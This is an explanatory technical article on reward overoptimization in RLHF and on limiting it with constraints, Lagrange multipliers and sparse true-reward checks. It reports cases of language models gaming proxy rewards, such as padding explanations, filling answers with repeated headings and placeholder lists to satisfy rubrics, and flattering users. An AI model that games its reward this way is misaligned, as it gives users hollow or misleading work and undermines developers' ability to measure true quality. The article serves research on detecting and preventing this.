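# Capping proxy-reward optimization with constraints and sparse true-reward checks

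## What goes wrong when a proxy reward is optimized without limit?

Developers train many AI systems, including language models, with a reward, which is a score that a program gives each output. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. A medical chatbot should give sound advice, but checking an answer takes a doctor's time, so training relies on a score that is easier to obtain, such as one from a second model trained on doctors' past verdicts. That score is a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the quality people want, and a *true label* is one expensive measurement of that quality on a single output.

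Optimizing a proxy reward usually raises the true reward at first. Past some point, the true reward often falls while the proxy keeps rising. Researchers call this *overoptimization*, or more loosely reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Policies, rewards and distance from the base model

A *policy* is the rule that turns an input into an output. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a *reward model*, which is trained on people's choices of the better of two responses to the same prompt and can then score new responses. Two summaries of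 a news story might get 0.8 and 0.3, and training then favors whatever distinguishes the first. If people preferred longer summaries only because those happened to contain more information, the reward model may reward length itself.

In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an introductory book on RLHF, Nathan Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, where the training data are too narrow. Overoptimization happens when training relies too heavily on an outside signal, so testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same proxy grades the responses.

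Developers often add several scores together, such as a helpfulness rating, a safety rating and a length penalty, each with its own weight. The components of this *composite reward* can interfere with each other. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 ChatGPT update that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes another case, in which its models mentioned goblins and gremlins far too often and the company removed a reward signal that favored them. GPT-5.5 had already begun training before anyone found the cause, and the mentions returned in that model.

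Researchers usually measure how far optimization has gone by the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the *base model*, which is the model before optimization against the proxy. They sample responses from the trained model, divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the base model answers "yes" to a question half the time and the trained model always does, the KL divergence is log 2, about 0.69. An unchanged model has a KL divergence of zero.

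*Best-of-n sampling* optimizes a proxy without training. It draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

### The rise and fall, measured

Practitioners knew about the effect well before anyone had measured it carefully, because tracing the curve takes more human judgments than most groups can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the human judges with a *gold reward model*, a fixed model whose scores are treated as the truth. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on such labels, then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout, without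 using it in the optimization.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score to zero at the base model. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a controls the early gain and b controls how quickly it erodes. Their fitted values depend on both the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gain peaked later and higher.

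The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold score for best-of-n then peaks at 1, when d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives about 148 samples. This is the *hacking threshold*, the optimization strength at which the true reward peaks. Reaching d = 3 takes about 22,000 samples, nearly 150 times as many, and the gold score drops to 0.75. At d = 4 it is 0.

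A small error in estimating the coefficients can lead someone to stop optimizing far from the true peak. If b is 0.3 instead of 0.25, the best-of-n peak moves from about 148 samples to about 43. The reinforcement-learning formula has b inside an exponent, and the same change moves the peak from d ≈ 20 to d ≈ 10.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying out shapes, so it is fair to ask how far the formulas can be trusted. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the gold scores well when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that this formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's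 verdicts used in place of the true reward.

Noise in the proxy does not by itself explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy partly selects for high noise. The expected true reward then rises by only Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy, or half a unit when the variances are equal, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy score keeps rising with length long after extra length has stopped helping.

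The usual way to limit optimization in RLHF is a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty had no benefit over stopping early, because the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. Leo Gao, discussing the paper online as leogao, was less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to training settings. KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy reward instead. That is one reason to limit the proxy's own value. Later work on composite rewards puts a *cap* on each component, ideally at its *proxy point*, the value at which the true reward peaks.

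A gold reward model measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, but it doesn't measure the gap between the labels and what people meant. leogao thought that gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty.

Training the proxy on more data raises the peak true reward, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and recorded the best gold score that best-of-n reached with each. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. Their theory gives the same form, and it implies that the KL divergence worth using grows only with the logarithm of the data.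 If the gain were exactly proportional to the square-root term, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

### The effect in 2026

A gold reward model is itself a learned model, so its quirks could explain the downturn. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can compute the truth. An access-control rule set looks at ten features of a request, such as the tool and the user's role, and allows or blocks it. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, the program can compute exactly which features decided each one. A language model with about 4 billion parameters had to explain decisions by citing the responsible features. The true reward compared the cited features with the real ones and penalized both omissions and extras. The researchers then trained the model against deliberately degraded versions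 of this check. One version checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model could always pass by citing nearly all of them.

After 150 training steps against that proxy, the model scored 0.940 on it over 96 held-out cases, while its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and one late example cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Training from the same starting point on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, so the training procedure did not cause the decline. These are start and end values, so they show that the true reward fell under the proxy but not when it peaked.

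The direction of the result is solid, but its size is uncertain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second software implementation, the padded proxy led to lower true reward than the exact-reward control in all ten runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the shortfall ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for why it was smaller.

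An experiment with rubric-based rewards shows the peak directly. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as "uses clear language". A language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they also tested the model on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, which served as the gold judge, graded those answers. The gold judge costs 20 times as much, so it is too expensive to grade every response during training.

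Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. The gold score fell more steeply on science questions, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the gold curve up or down without changing its shape. They also examined the responses, because errors that vary with the policy could change the shape. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied the structural criteria but added little content. Their remedy, leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best, while the peaks stayed at about the same height.

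The timing of the peak depends on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also trained a medical model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Even then, judges who compared whole responses without a rubric preferred the base model, so a stronger judge solves only part of the problem when the rubric is flawed.

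A proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how far one can optimize against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models using two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. With one reasoning judge, the story-writing model's gold rating, measured as an Elo score, rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

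Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately introduced a flaw by adding a fixed bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response showed a chosen quirk, such as praising itself or using certain words. Hacking began at step 68 in one setting and at step 478 in another, and it never appeared in two of the eight settings. It started earlier where the quirk already tended to accompany good answers.

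Some flawed proxies do no harm, so Lambert's claim that overoptimization is unavoidable in RLHF is too strong as a prediction about any single run. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its value is wrong everywhere, but it still ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot lower the expected true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues found something similar in practice when models trained with a checker that lacked one access rule turned out about as good as models trained with the exact reward. Other proxies may do damage from the first step, in which case they should not be optimized at all.

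A developer who starts a run does not know whether the true reward will peak, or when. The proxy reward can't be used to detect the peak, because it rises both before and after it. True labels could, but collecting them for every output costs too much. Giving the proxy a fixed weight does not solve the problem either, because the weight sets how strongly training optimizes the proxy, not where training ends up. A constraint could set the end point directly, but only if the developer knew where to put it. The remaining problem is how to limit training when the peak's location is unknown and only a few true labels are available to find it.

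## How does a constraint limit a proxy differently from a weight?

Suppose a base model averages 0 on a helpfulness score, and checks of the true reward suggest that quality peaks when the average is 2. A developer using a constraint can specify 2 directly, and training then adjusts the weight to reach that average, whereas a developer using a weight has to guess which value will produce it.

### From a weighted sum to a constraint

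Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds further rewards, each with a threshold. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of these problems, in which a controller minimizes one cost while keeping others within limits. A network operator might minimize delay, for example, while keeping throughput above some level. Written with rewards, the problem is

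$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge \theta_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

Here V₀ is the expected total of the main reward under policy π, each other V is the expected total of a constrained reward, and each θ is a threshold. Reversing an inequality turns a minimum into a maximum, and an equality fixes the value at θ.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied this framework to overoptimization. Among the variants they tried is one that stays as close as possible to the base model while holding each proxy at its cap. For one proxy r, a weight w and a cap c, the weighted and capped problems are

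$$\max_\pi \; w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_\pi \; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = c$$

where π₀ is the base model. The weighted problem always gives credit for a higher score. The capped problem gives none for an average above c.

The usual way to solve the capped problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier m, a weight that training itself adjusts, and combine everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

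$$L(\pi, m) = m\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - c) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Training chooses the policy to maximize L and the multiplier m to minimize it. If the policy's average score differs from c, some choice of m makes L arbitrarily negative. So the policy must meet the constraint, and among policies that do, L is highest for the one closest to the base model.

In the *policy step*, m stays fixed. The term −mc doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy maximizes m times the average score minus the KL divergence. That policy is the exponential tilt of the base model:

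$$\pi_m(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{m\,r(y)}}{Z_m}$$

Here y is a response and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of the tilted policy, the objective is log Z minus the KL divergence between π and the tilted policy. That divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the tilted policy is best.

In the *multiplier step*, the policy stays fixed. The slope of L with respect to m is the average score minus c, so a downhill step of size η gives

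$$m \leftarrow m + \eta\,(c - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r])$$

The multiplier rises when the average is below the cap and falls when it is above. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying this distribution by an exponential shifts it without changing its shape, so the tilted policy's scores have mean m and variance 1. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is m²/2.

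Suppose also that a response with score r has a true reward of r − r²/4, which rises until r = 2 and then falls. The average of r² under the tilted policy is m² + 1, so the average true reward is m − (m² + 1)/4. This average is −0.25 for the base model, peaks at 0.75 at the proxy point, m = 2, and falls back to −0.25 at m = 4.

Suppose the cap is 2, the step size is 0.5, and m starts at 0. The base model's average is 2 below the cap, so m rises by half of that, to 1. The policy then averages 1, which is 1 below the cap, so m rises to 1.5, and the gap keeps halving with each update.

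| Multiplier and average proxy reward | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.75 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 0.75 |

A slightly wrong cap does little harm, because the curve is flat near its top. The loss is (c − 2)²/4, which is 0.01 for a cap that is 10% too low and 0.25 for a cap at half the right value.

The cap applies to the average score, and individual scores still vary around that average. At the proxy point, about 2.3% of responses score above 4, where the true reward is negative.

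### Why a multiplier may need to be negative

If the constraint only requires the average score to be *at least* c, the multiplier cannot go below zero, so training stops raising the average once it is high enough, but the constraint never lowers it. With an equality constraint, the multiplier can turn negative, and the tilt then favors responses with lower scores.

With one proxy this rarely matters, because the KL term already pulls the proxy's average back towards the base model. It matters more when several proxies rise together. Suppose proxies A and B both have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model, with a correlation of 0.8, and the cap is 2 for A and 1 for B. A tilt with multipliers a and b gives A an average of a + 0.8b and B an average of 0.8a + b.

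If both constraints are minimums, a = 2 and b = 0 meet them at the smallest KL divergence, which is 2. But B then averages 1.6, well past its cap, because raising A also raises B. Equality constraints require a = 3.33 and b = −1.67, so training favors responses that are high on A but unusually low on B for their level of A. Both averages then equal their caps, at a KL divergence of 2.5. The extra divergence is justified only if exceeding B's cap would harm the true reward.

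### What a cap adds to a well-chosen weight

In the one-proxy example, a weight of 2 and a cap of 2 produce the same policy. If training can reach any probability distribution over responses, the KL term makes the objective strictly concave, so each multiplier has exactly one best policy. The constrained solution is the best policy for the right multiplier. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove this for a reward with a required minimum, provided some policy can exceed the minimum. A cap therefore can't beat a perfectly chosen weight in this setting, but it removes the need to choose the weight.

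The right weight depends on the base model as well as on the proxy. Suppose a different base model's scores have twice the spread, with a standard deviation of 2. Each unit of m now moves the average by 4, so a weight of 2 takes the average to 8, where the true reward is −9. A cap of 2 still leads to an average of 2, with a multiplier of 0.5 and a true reward of 0, the best available at this spread. The old KL divergence limit of 2 would not work for this model, because it now allows an average of 4 and a true reward of −1. The same cap works for both models because the true reward here depends only on the score. If the new model produced its scores in a different way, the proxy point could move too.

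A cap is also easier to interpret than a weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) expresses each constraint as a limit on the share of cases in which something unwanted happens. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid containing lava, with limits of 1% each on stepping on lava and on letting its battery fall below a tenth of its charge. A person can judge whether 1% is acceptable, but a penalty weight of 3 is hard to interpret until someone has trained with it.

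The right weight also depends on how long training lasts. Suppose each day of training moves the policy half the remaining distance to its final tilt. A developer who tunes the weight on one-day runs will choose 4, since one day at that weight brings the average to 2. After three days the average is 3.5, and the true reward has dropped from 0.75 to 0.19. An adjustable multiplier would fall once the average passed 2. Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training small dialogue models for three times as long as their tuning runs. The capped method maintained its evaluation score better than the weighted one, though they ran only three random seeds.

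### When no fixed weight gives the right policy

Without the KL term, the match between caps and weights can fail. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example with only two actions. The first costs 1 and the second costs nothing, but a constraint requires a probability x of at least one half for the first action. The cheapest solution is x = 1/2. The Lagrangian, which the policy now minimizes, is

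$$x + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - x\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2} + (1 - \lambda)\,x$$

The best choice is x = 0 if the multiplier λ is below 1 and x = 1 if it is above 1. At λ = 1, the correct multiplier, every x is equally good, so no weight makes x = 1/2 the only best choice.

A linear objective always has a best policy that never randomizes, while the constrained solution may have to randomize. Szepesvári credits the need for randomization to Altman's book. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives a problem whose solution no linear combination of the rewards produces. It makes the multipliers part of the state so that the policy can respond as they change. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that no reward that stays fixed over time can express this whole class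 of problems.

Moskovitz and colleagues cite Szepesvári's argument as a reason to keep adjusting the multipliers in RLHF. The argument doesn't quite apply to their preferred methods, which use the KL divergence as the main objective, because ties cannot arise in the ideal version of that problem. Adjustment can still be useful, because when the KL term is weak, a small error in a multiplier can change the policy a lot. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes a problem with two responses in which the more rewarding one may have a probability of at most 0.3. The base model already gives it 0.3, and the KL divergence has a weight of 0.05. The correct multiplier is 1, but fixing the multiplier at 0.9 raises the restricted response's probability to 0.76, and fixing it at 1.1 lowers that probability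 to about 0.05.

### Why training can oscillate

The calculation that gave 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 assumed that the policy reaches its best tilt before each change in the multiplier. Real training moves the policy only part of the way. Suppose it covers a tenth of the distance in each round, with everything else unchanged. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy lags, and reaches 4.87 in the eighth round. The average score passes 2 in the ninth round and reaches 2.96 in the fifteenth, where the true reward is only 0.52. The average score then falls, and the swings shrink slowly. Someone who stopped training in the fifteenth round would deploy an overoptimized model even though the cap was exactly right.

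A large step size can cause the same problem even without lag. For the base model with a standard deviation of 2, a step size of 0.5 makes the multiplier alternate between 0 and 1 forever, so the average score alternates between 0 and 4. The cap removes the need to retune the weight, but the step size still needs tuning.

The standard guarantee is that if the problem is concave in the policy and linear in the multiplier, the average of the policies visited during training approaches the constrained solution. In Szepesvári's two-action problem, x can keep swinging between 0 and 1 while its average approaches one half. Developers deploy the final policy, however, and averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behavior. They could store many versions and pick one at random for each request, but a mixture may hit the cap and still have a low true reward. In the normal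 example, an equal mixture of policies with average scores of 0 and 4 has an average score of 2 and a true reward of −0.25.

Szepesvári also found that, in simulations of the two-action problem, only the more slowly updated variable settled. Most papers that use two speeds update the multiplier slowly, which leaves the policy swinging. In the normal example, a slow multiplier works well because the KL term gives the policy a single best response to each multiplier value.

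### Steadier multiplier updates

One remedy is to bound the multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues passed each one through a function that kept it between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for equality constraints. With one proxy, a weight of s on the score leaves 1 − s for the KL term. The ratio s/(1 − s) replaces m, so the example needs s = 2/3. Moskovitz and colleagues also used little momentum, the carry-over from earlier updates, because otherwise a multiplier stayed high long after the policy had met its constraint.

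Bounds on the weights can be too tight to let a proxy reach its cap. With two proxies, the formula sets the KL term's weight to 2 minus the sum of the two bounded weights. If the second proxy's weight is zero, the first proxy's weight can never exceed the KL term's. In the normal-distribution example, the average could then not rise above 1, so it could not reach a cap of 2.

Another remedy comes from control engineering. The ordinary update accumulates past gaps between the score and the cap, so the multiplier is still high when the policy reaches the cap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added two terms to the update, one for the current gap and one for how fast the gap is changing. These terms reduce overshoot by lowering the multiplier as the policy approaches the cap.

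A quadratic penalty on the gap has a similar steadying effect. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one for constraints that must hold in every state. In the normal example, adding half the squared gap as a penalty makes the first policy average 1 instead of 0, before the multiplier changes. The penalty is zero at the cap, so the final answer stays the same. The penalty also breaks the tie in Szepesvári's problem, because only x = 1/2 avoids it when the multiplier is 1.

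Li and colleagues use *optimistic* updates, which are based on a prediction of the next gap. In their language-model experiment, the multiplier is updated using twice the current gap minus the previous one, so if the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, the update uses 0.6. Over many rounds, these updates add up to the ordinary update plus a term for the current gap, which makes them close to the control-engineering remedy. In the slow-training example, optimistic updates lower the highest average score from 2.96 to 2.63.

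They prove that the final policy and multiplier converge, not just their averages, when the method updates response probabilities directly. The remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For neural networks, they prove only that training gets close to the solution, and how close depends on the errors in each update. Both results assume that rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin. *ReLOAD* (2023), an earlier optimistic method, has a similar guarantee for constrained decision processes without a KL term. In its experiments, ReLOAD did better than training on the fixed reward given by the optimal multipliers.

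Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful within a safety limit. The optimistic version of the method met the limit, while the ordinary version produced a less safe model. Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable, so the comparison does not show how it would perform with careful tuning. The helpfulness and safety models used in training also graded the results, so the experiment tested how well each method controlled the proxies and did not measure the true reward.

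Even a stable update to the multiplier can fail if another part of training cancels it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the reward is m times the proxy, with the KL term kept separate. Doubling m doubles both each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged and only the sign of m matters.

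With several rewards, the cancellation is only partial, but Girgis and colleagues show that changing one multiplier alters the influence of all the others. They standardize each reward separately before applying the multipliers. This method no longer optimizes exactly the original Lagrangian, but it satisfied the constraints better in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, with equal or better task performance.

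### Doing without multiplier updates

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty weight, λ. Its method, CS-RLHF, maximizes a helpfulness reward minus λ times the amount by which the average harm score exceeds its limit, so the penalty applies only while the average is over the limit.

In the normal example, the matching penalty is λ times any shortfall below 2. If λ is 1, the policy stops at an average of 1. Any λ of 2 or more brings the average to exactly 2, because the penalty stops pushing it up there. An ordinary weight of 5 would take the average to 5 and the true reward to −1.5, while a penalty with λ = 5 still stops the average at 2. The developer therefore only needs a λ at least as large as the correct multiplier. However, the penalty's effect switches on and off abruptly at the limit, so noisy estimates of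 the average can make training jitter around it.

The guarantee holds because violating the limit can raise the objective only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the gain is at most R, so a penalty coefficient λ of R/ε keeps the violation below ε. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards between −R and R, but the gain can then be as large as 2R, so the coefficient has to be doubled. In practice they choose a moderate λ by experiment and do not use R. The guarantee also covers only the average harm score, so individual responses can still be harmful.

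Across 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe-RLHF, an earlier method with a changing multiplier, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. CS-RLHF also used a new harm model, trained on absolute safe or unsafe labels instead of comparisons. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed penalty and how much from the new harm model.

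The multiplier can also be found before any training. Putting the best policy for each m back into the Lagrangian leaves the *dual function*, which depends only on m:

$$g(m) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{m r}\right] - m\,c$$

The expectation is over the base model's own responses, so a developer can estimate it by scoring a sample of them. In the normal example, g(m) = m²/2 − 2m, which is lowest at m = 2. The dual is always convex, so a one-dimensional search finds its minimum.

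Latham and Moharrami apply this idea to a fixed set of human comparisons and show how to limit the search for the correct multiplier. For any policy that exceeds the required score, the multiplier is at most what the policy loses in the main objective divided by the margin. A policy averaging 3 in the normal example exceeds the requirement of 2 by 1, at a KL divergence of 4.5, so the multiplier is at most 4.5. Halving the interval from 0 to 4.5 ten times locates the multiplier to within 0.005. One version of their method raises the required score to allow for errors in the learned rewards, and with high probability the resulting policy meets the original requirement.

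The test used about 74,000 prompts, each with two existing responses. The policy maximized a learned safety score while keeping a learned helpfulness score above a threshold, set 70% of the way from the starting policy's average to the highest average available. The estimated violation fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and was zero on about 7,000 test prompts. The safety score also improved, from −1.90 to −1.60. This is good evidence that the search can meet a threshold on learned scores. It is little evidence about the true reward, since no one made new judgments of the chosen responses, and choosing between two given responses is far easier than writing new ones. The run also used an averaged multiplier and an improvised step size, which the guarantees do not cover.

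Estimates from reweighted base responses become less reliable as the cap moves further from the base model's average score. In the normal example, reweighting 1,000 base responses to an average of 2 gives estimates about as reliable as 18 direct samples would. At an average of 3, the equivalent is less than one direct sample. Li and colleagues also note that a neural network may be unable to reproduce the ideal tilted policy. A multiplier calculated in advance may then give the trained model a different average from the one intended, so the developer still has to measure the model's scores and adjust the multiplier.

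## How are the caps found by checking the true reward?

So far the cap has been a given number, which is reasonable when it expresses something people require. For example, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) compares models trained under several limits on harmfulness. Looser limits gave more helpful but less harmless answers, and a person can choose a limit based on that trade-off.

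A proxy point has to be measured because it depends on how the proxy and the true reward behave during training. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed two procedures for finding the caps. One fits a surface to measurements from many training runs, and the other searches for them during a single run.

### The experimental setting

Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a dataset of transcribed conversations between people. The model reads a snippet of conversation and writes the next utterance. The dataset has about 35,000 utterances for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

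Both proxies compare the model's reply with the reply in the transcript. METEOR scores the overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of six automatic text metrics, with no human ratings, as a stand-in for the true reward. Three of the metrics (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) measure word overlap with the transcript, and the other three measure the diversity of the model's text. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

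The experimenters picked these metrics to make Goodhart's law hold for both proxies, rather than to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether a procedure can find a peak they already knew was there, and can't show how often real proxies overoptimize. The evaluation score is also a weak guide to whether a reply makes sense. In a conversation about a sore throat, one model asked for a name and then wrote "Moth" twice, which scored 0.60. The highest score among the six trained models' replies to that prompt was 0.70.

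### Fitting a surface to several runs

The multi-run procedure starts by training on one proxy at a time with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. There is no KL penalty, so nothing stops a run from going past the peak in its evaluation score. Moskovitz and colleagues did five runs per proxy, each of 128,000 steps, and by default used 20 measurements from each run. Each measurement consists of the average METEOR score, the average intent score and the evaluation score at that point in the run. In both sets of runs, the evaluation score rose and then fell.

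They then pooled the measurements and fitted a polynomial of degree 10 that predicts the evaluation score from the two proxies:

$$\hat T(x, y) = \sum_{i + j \le 10} c_{ij}\, x^i y^j$$

Here x is the average intent score, y is the average METEOR score, and c are the coefficients that minimize the squared prediction error. The fitted surface peaks at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, and these values become the caps. The peak is the maximum of the fitted surface rather than the best measurement, so it can lie at a point no run reached.

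A polynomial of this degree can vary widely where there is no data to constrain it. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore estimated how densely the measurements covered each part of the plane, and ignored the surface wherever the density fell below a threshold. They describe this mask as purely heuristic. They took the highest point on a grid as the maximum, and a numerical optimizer gave almost the same answer.

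The data constrain the fitted surface only loosely. A degree-10 polynomial in two variables has 66 coefficients, and ten runs with 20 measurements each supply only 200 data points. When Moskovitz and colleagues refitted the surface with 10 and then 5 measurements per run, it kept its basic shape, and its maximum stayed in the region where both proxies are high. This is somewhat reassuring, but 5 measurements per run give only 50 data points, which can't determine 66 coefficients. The last surface must therefore depend partly on how the fitting software chooses among equally good fits. All three surfaces also came from the same ten runs, so we don't know whether ten new runs would produce the same caps.

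A single proxy can be capped without fitting a surface. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for a learned reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, using gold scores from a larger model. They ran uncapped training several times, noted where the gold score began to fall in each run, and set the cap at the most conservative of those points.

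### Why the joint peak differs from the separate peaks

The fitted maximum was in a different place from the peaks in each proxy's own runs, so setting the two caps from those peaks, though simplest, would miss it. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation between the proxies.

The two proxies from the previous section, which have a correlation of 0.8, show how this can happen. Write A and B for their averages under the trained policy, and suppose the average true reward is

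$$T(A, B) = 5 - (A - 2)^2 - (B - 1)^2$$

The true reward is 0 for the base model and has a joint peak of 5 at A = 2 and B = 1. Training on proxy A alone also raises B, to 0.8 times A. Substituting B = 0.8A and setting the slope to zero gives a peak at A = 1.71. The true reward starts falling before A reaches 2 because B has already passed 1. Training on B alone gives a peak at B = 1.59, well past 1, because the accompanying rise in A still increases the true reward.

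Capping both proxies at their separate peaks, 1.71 and 1.59, would give a true reward of 4.57. That is worse than training on A alone and stopping at its peak, which gives 4.78.

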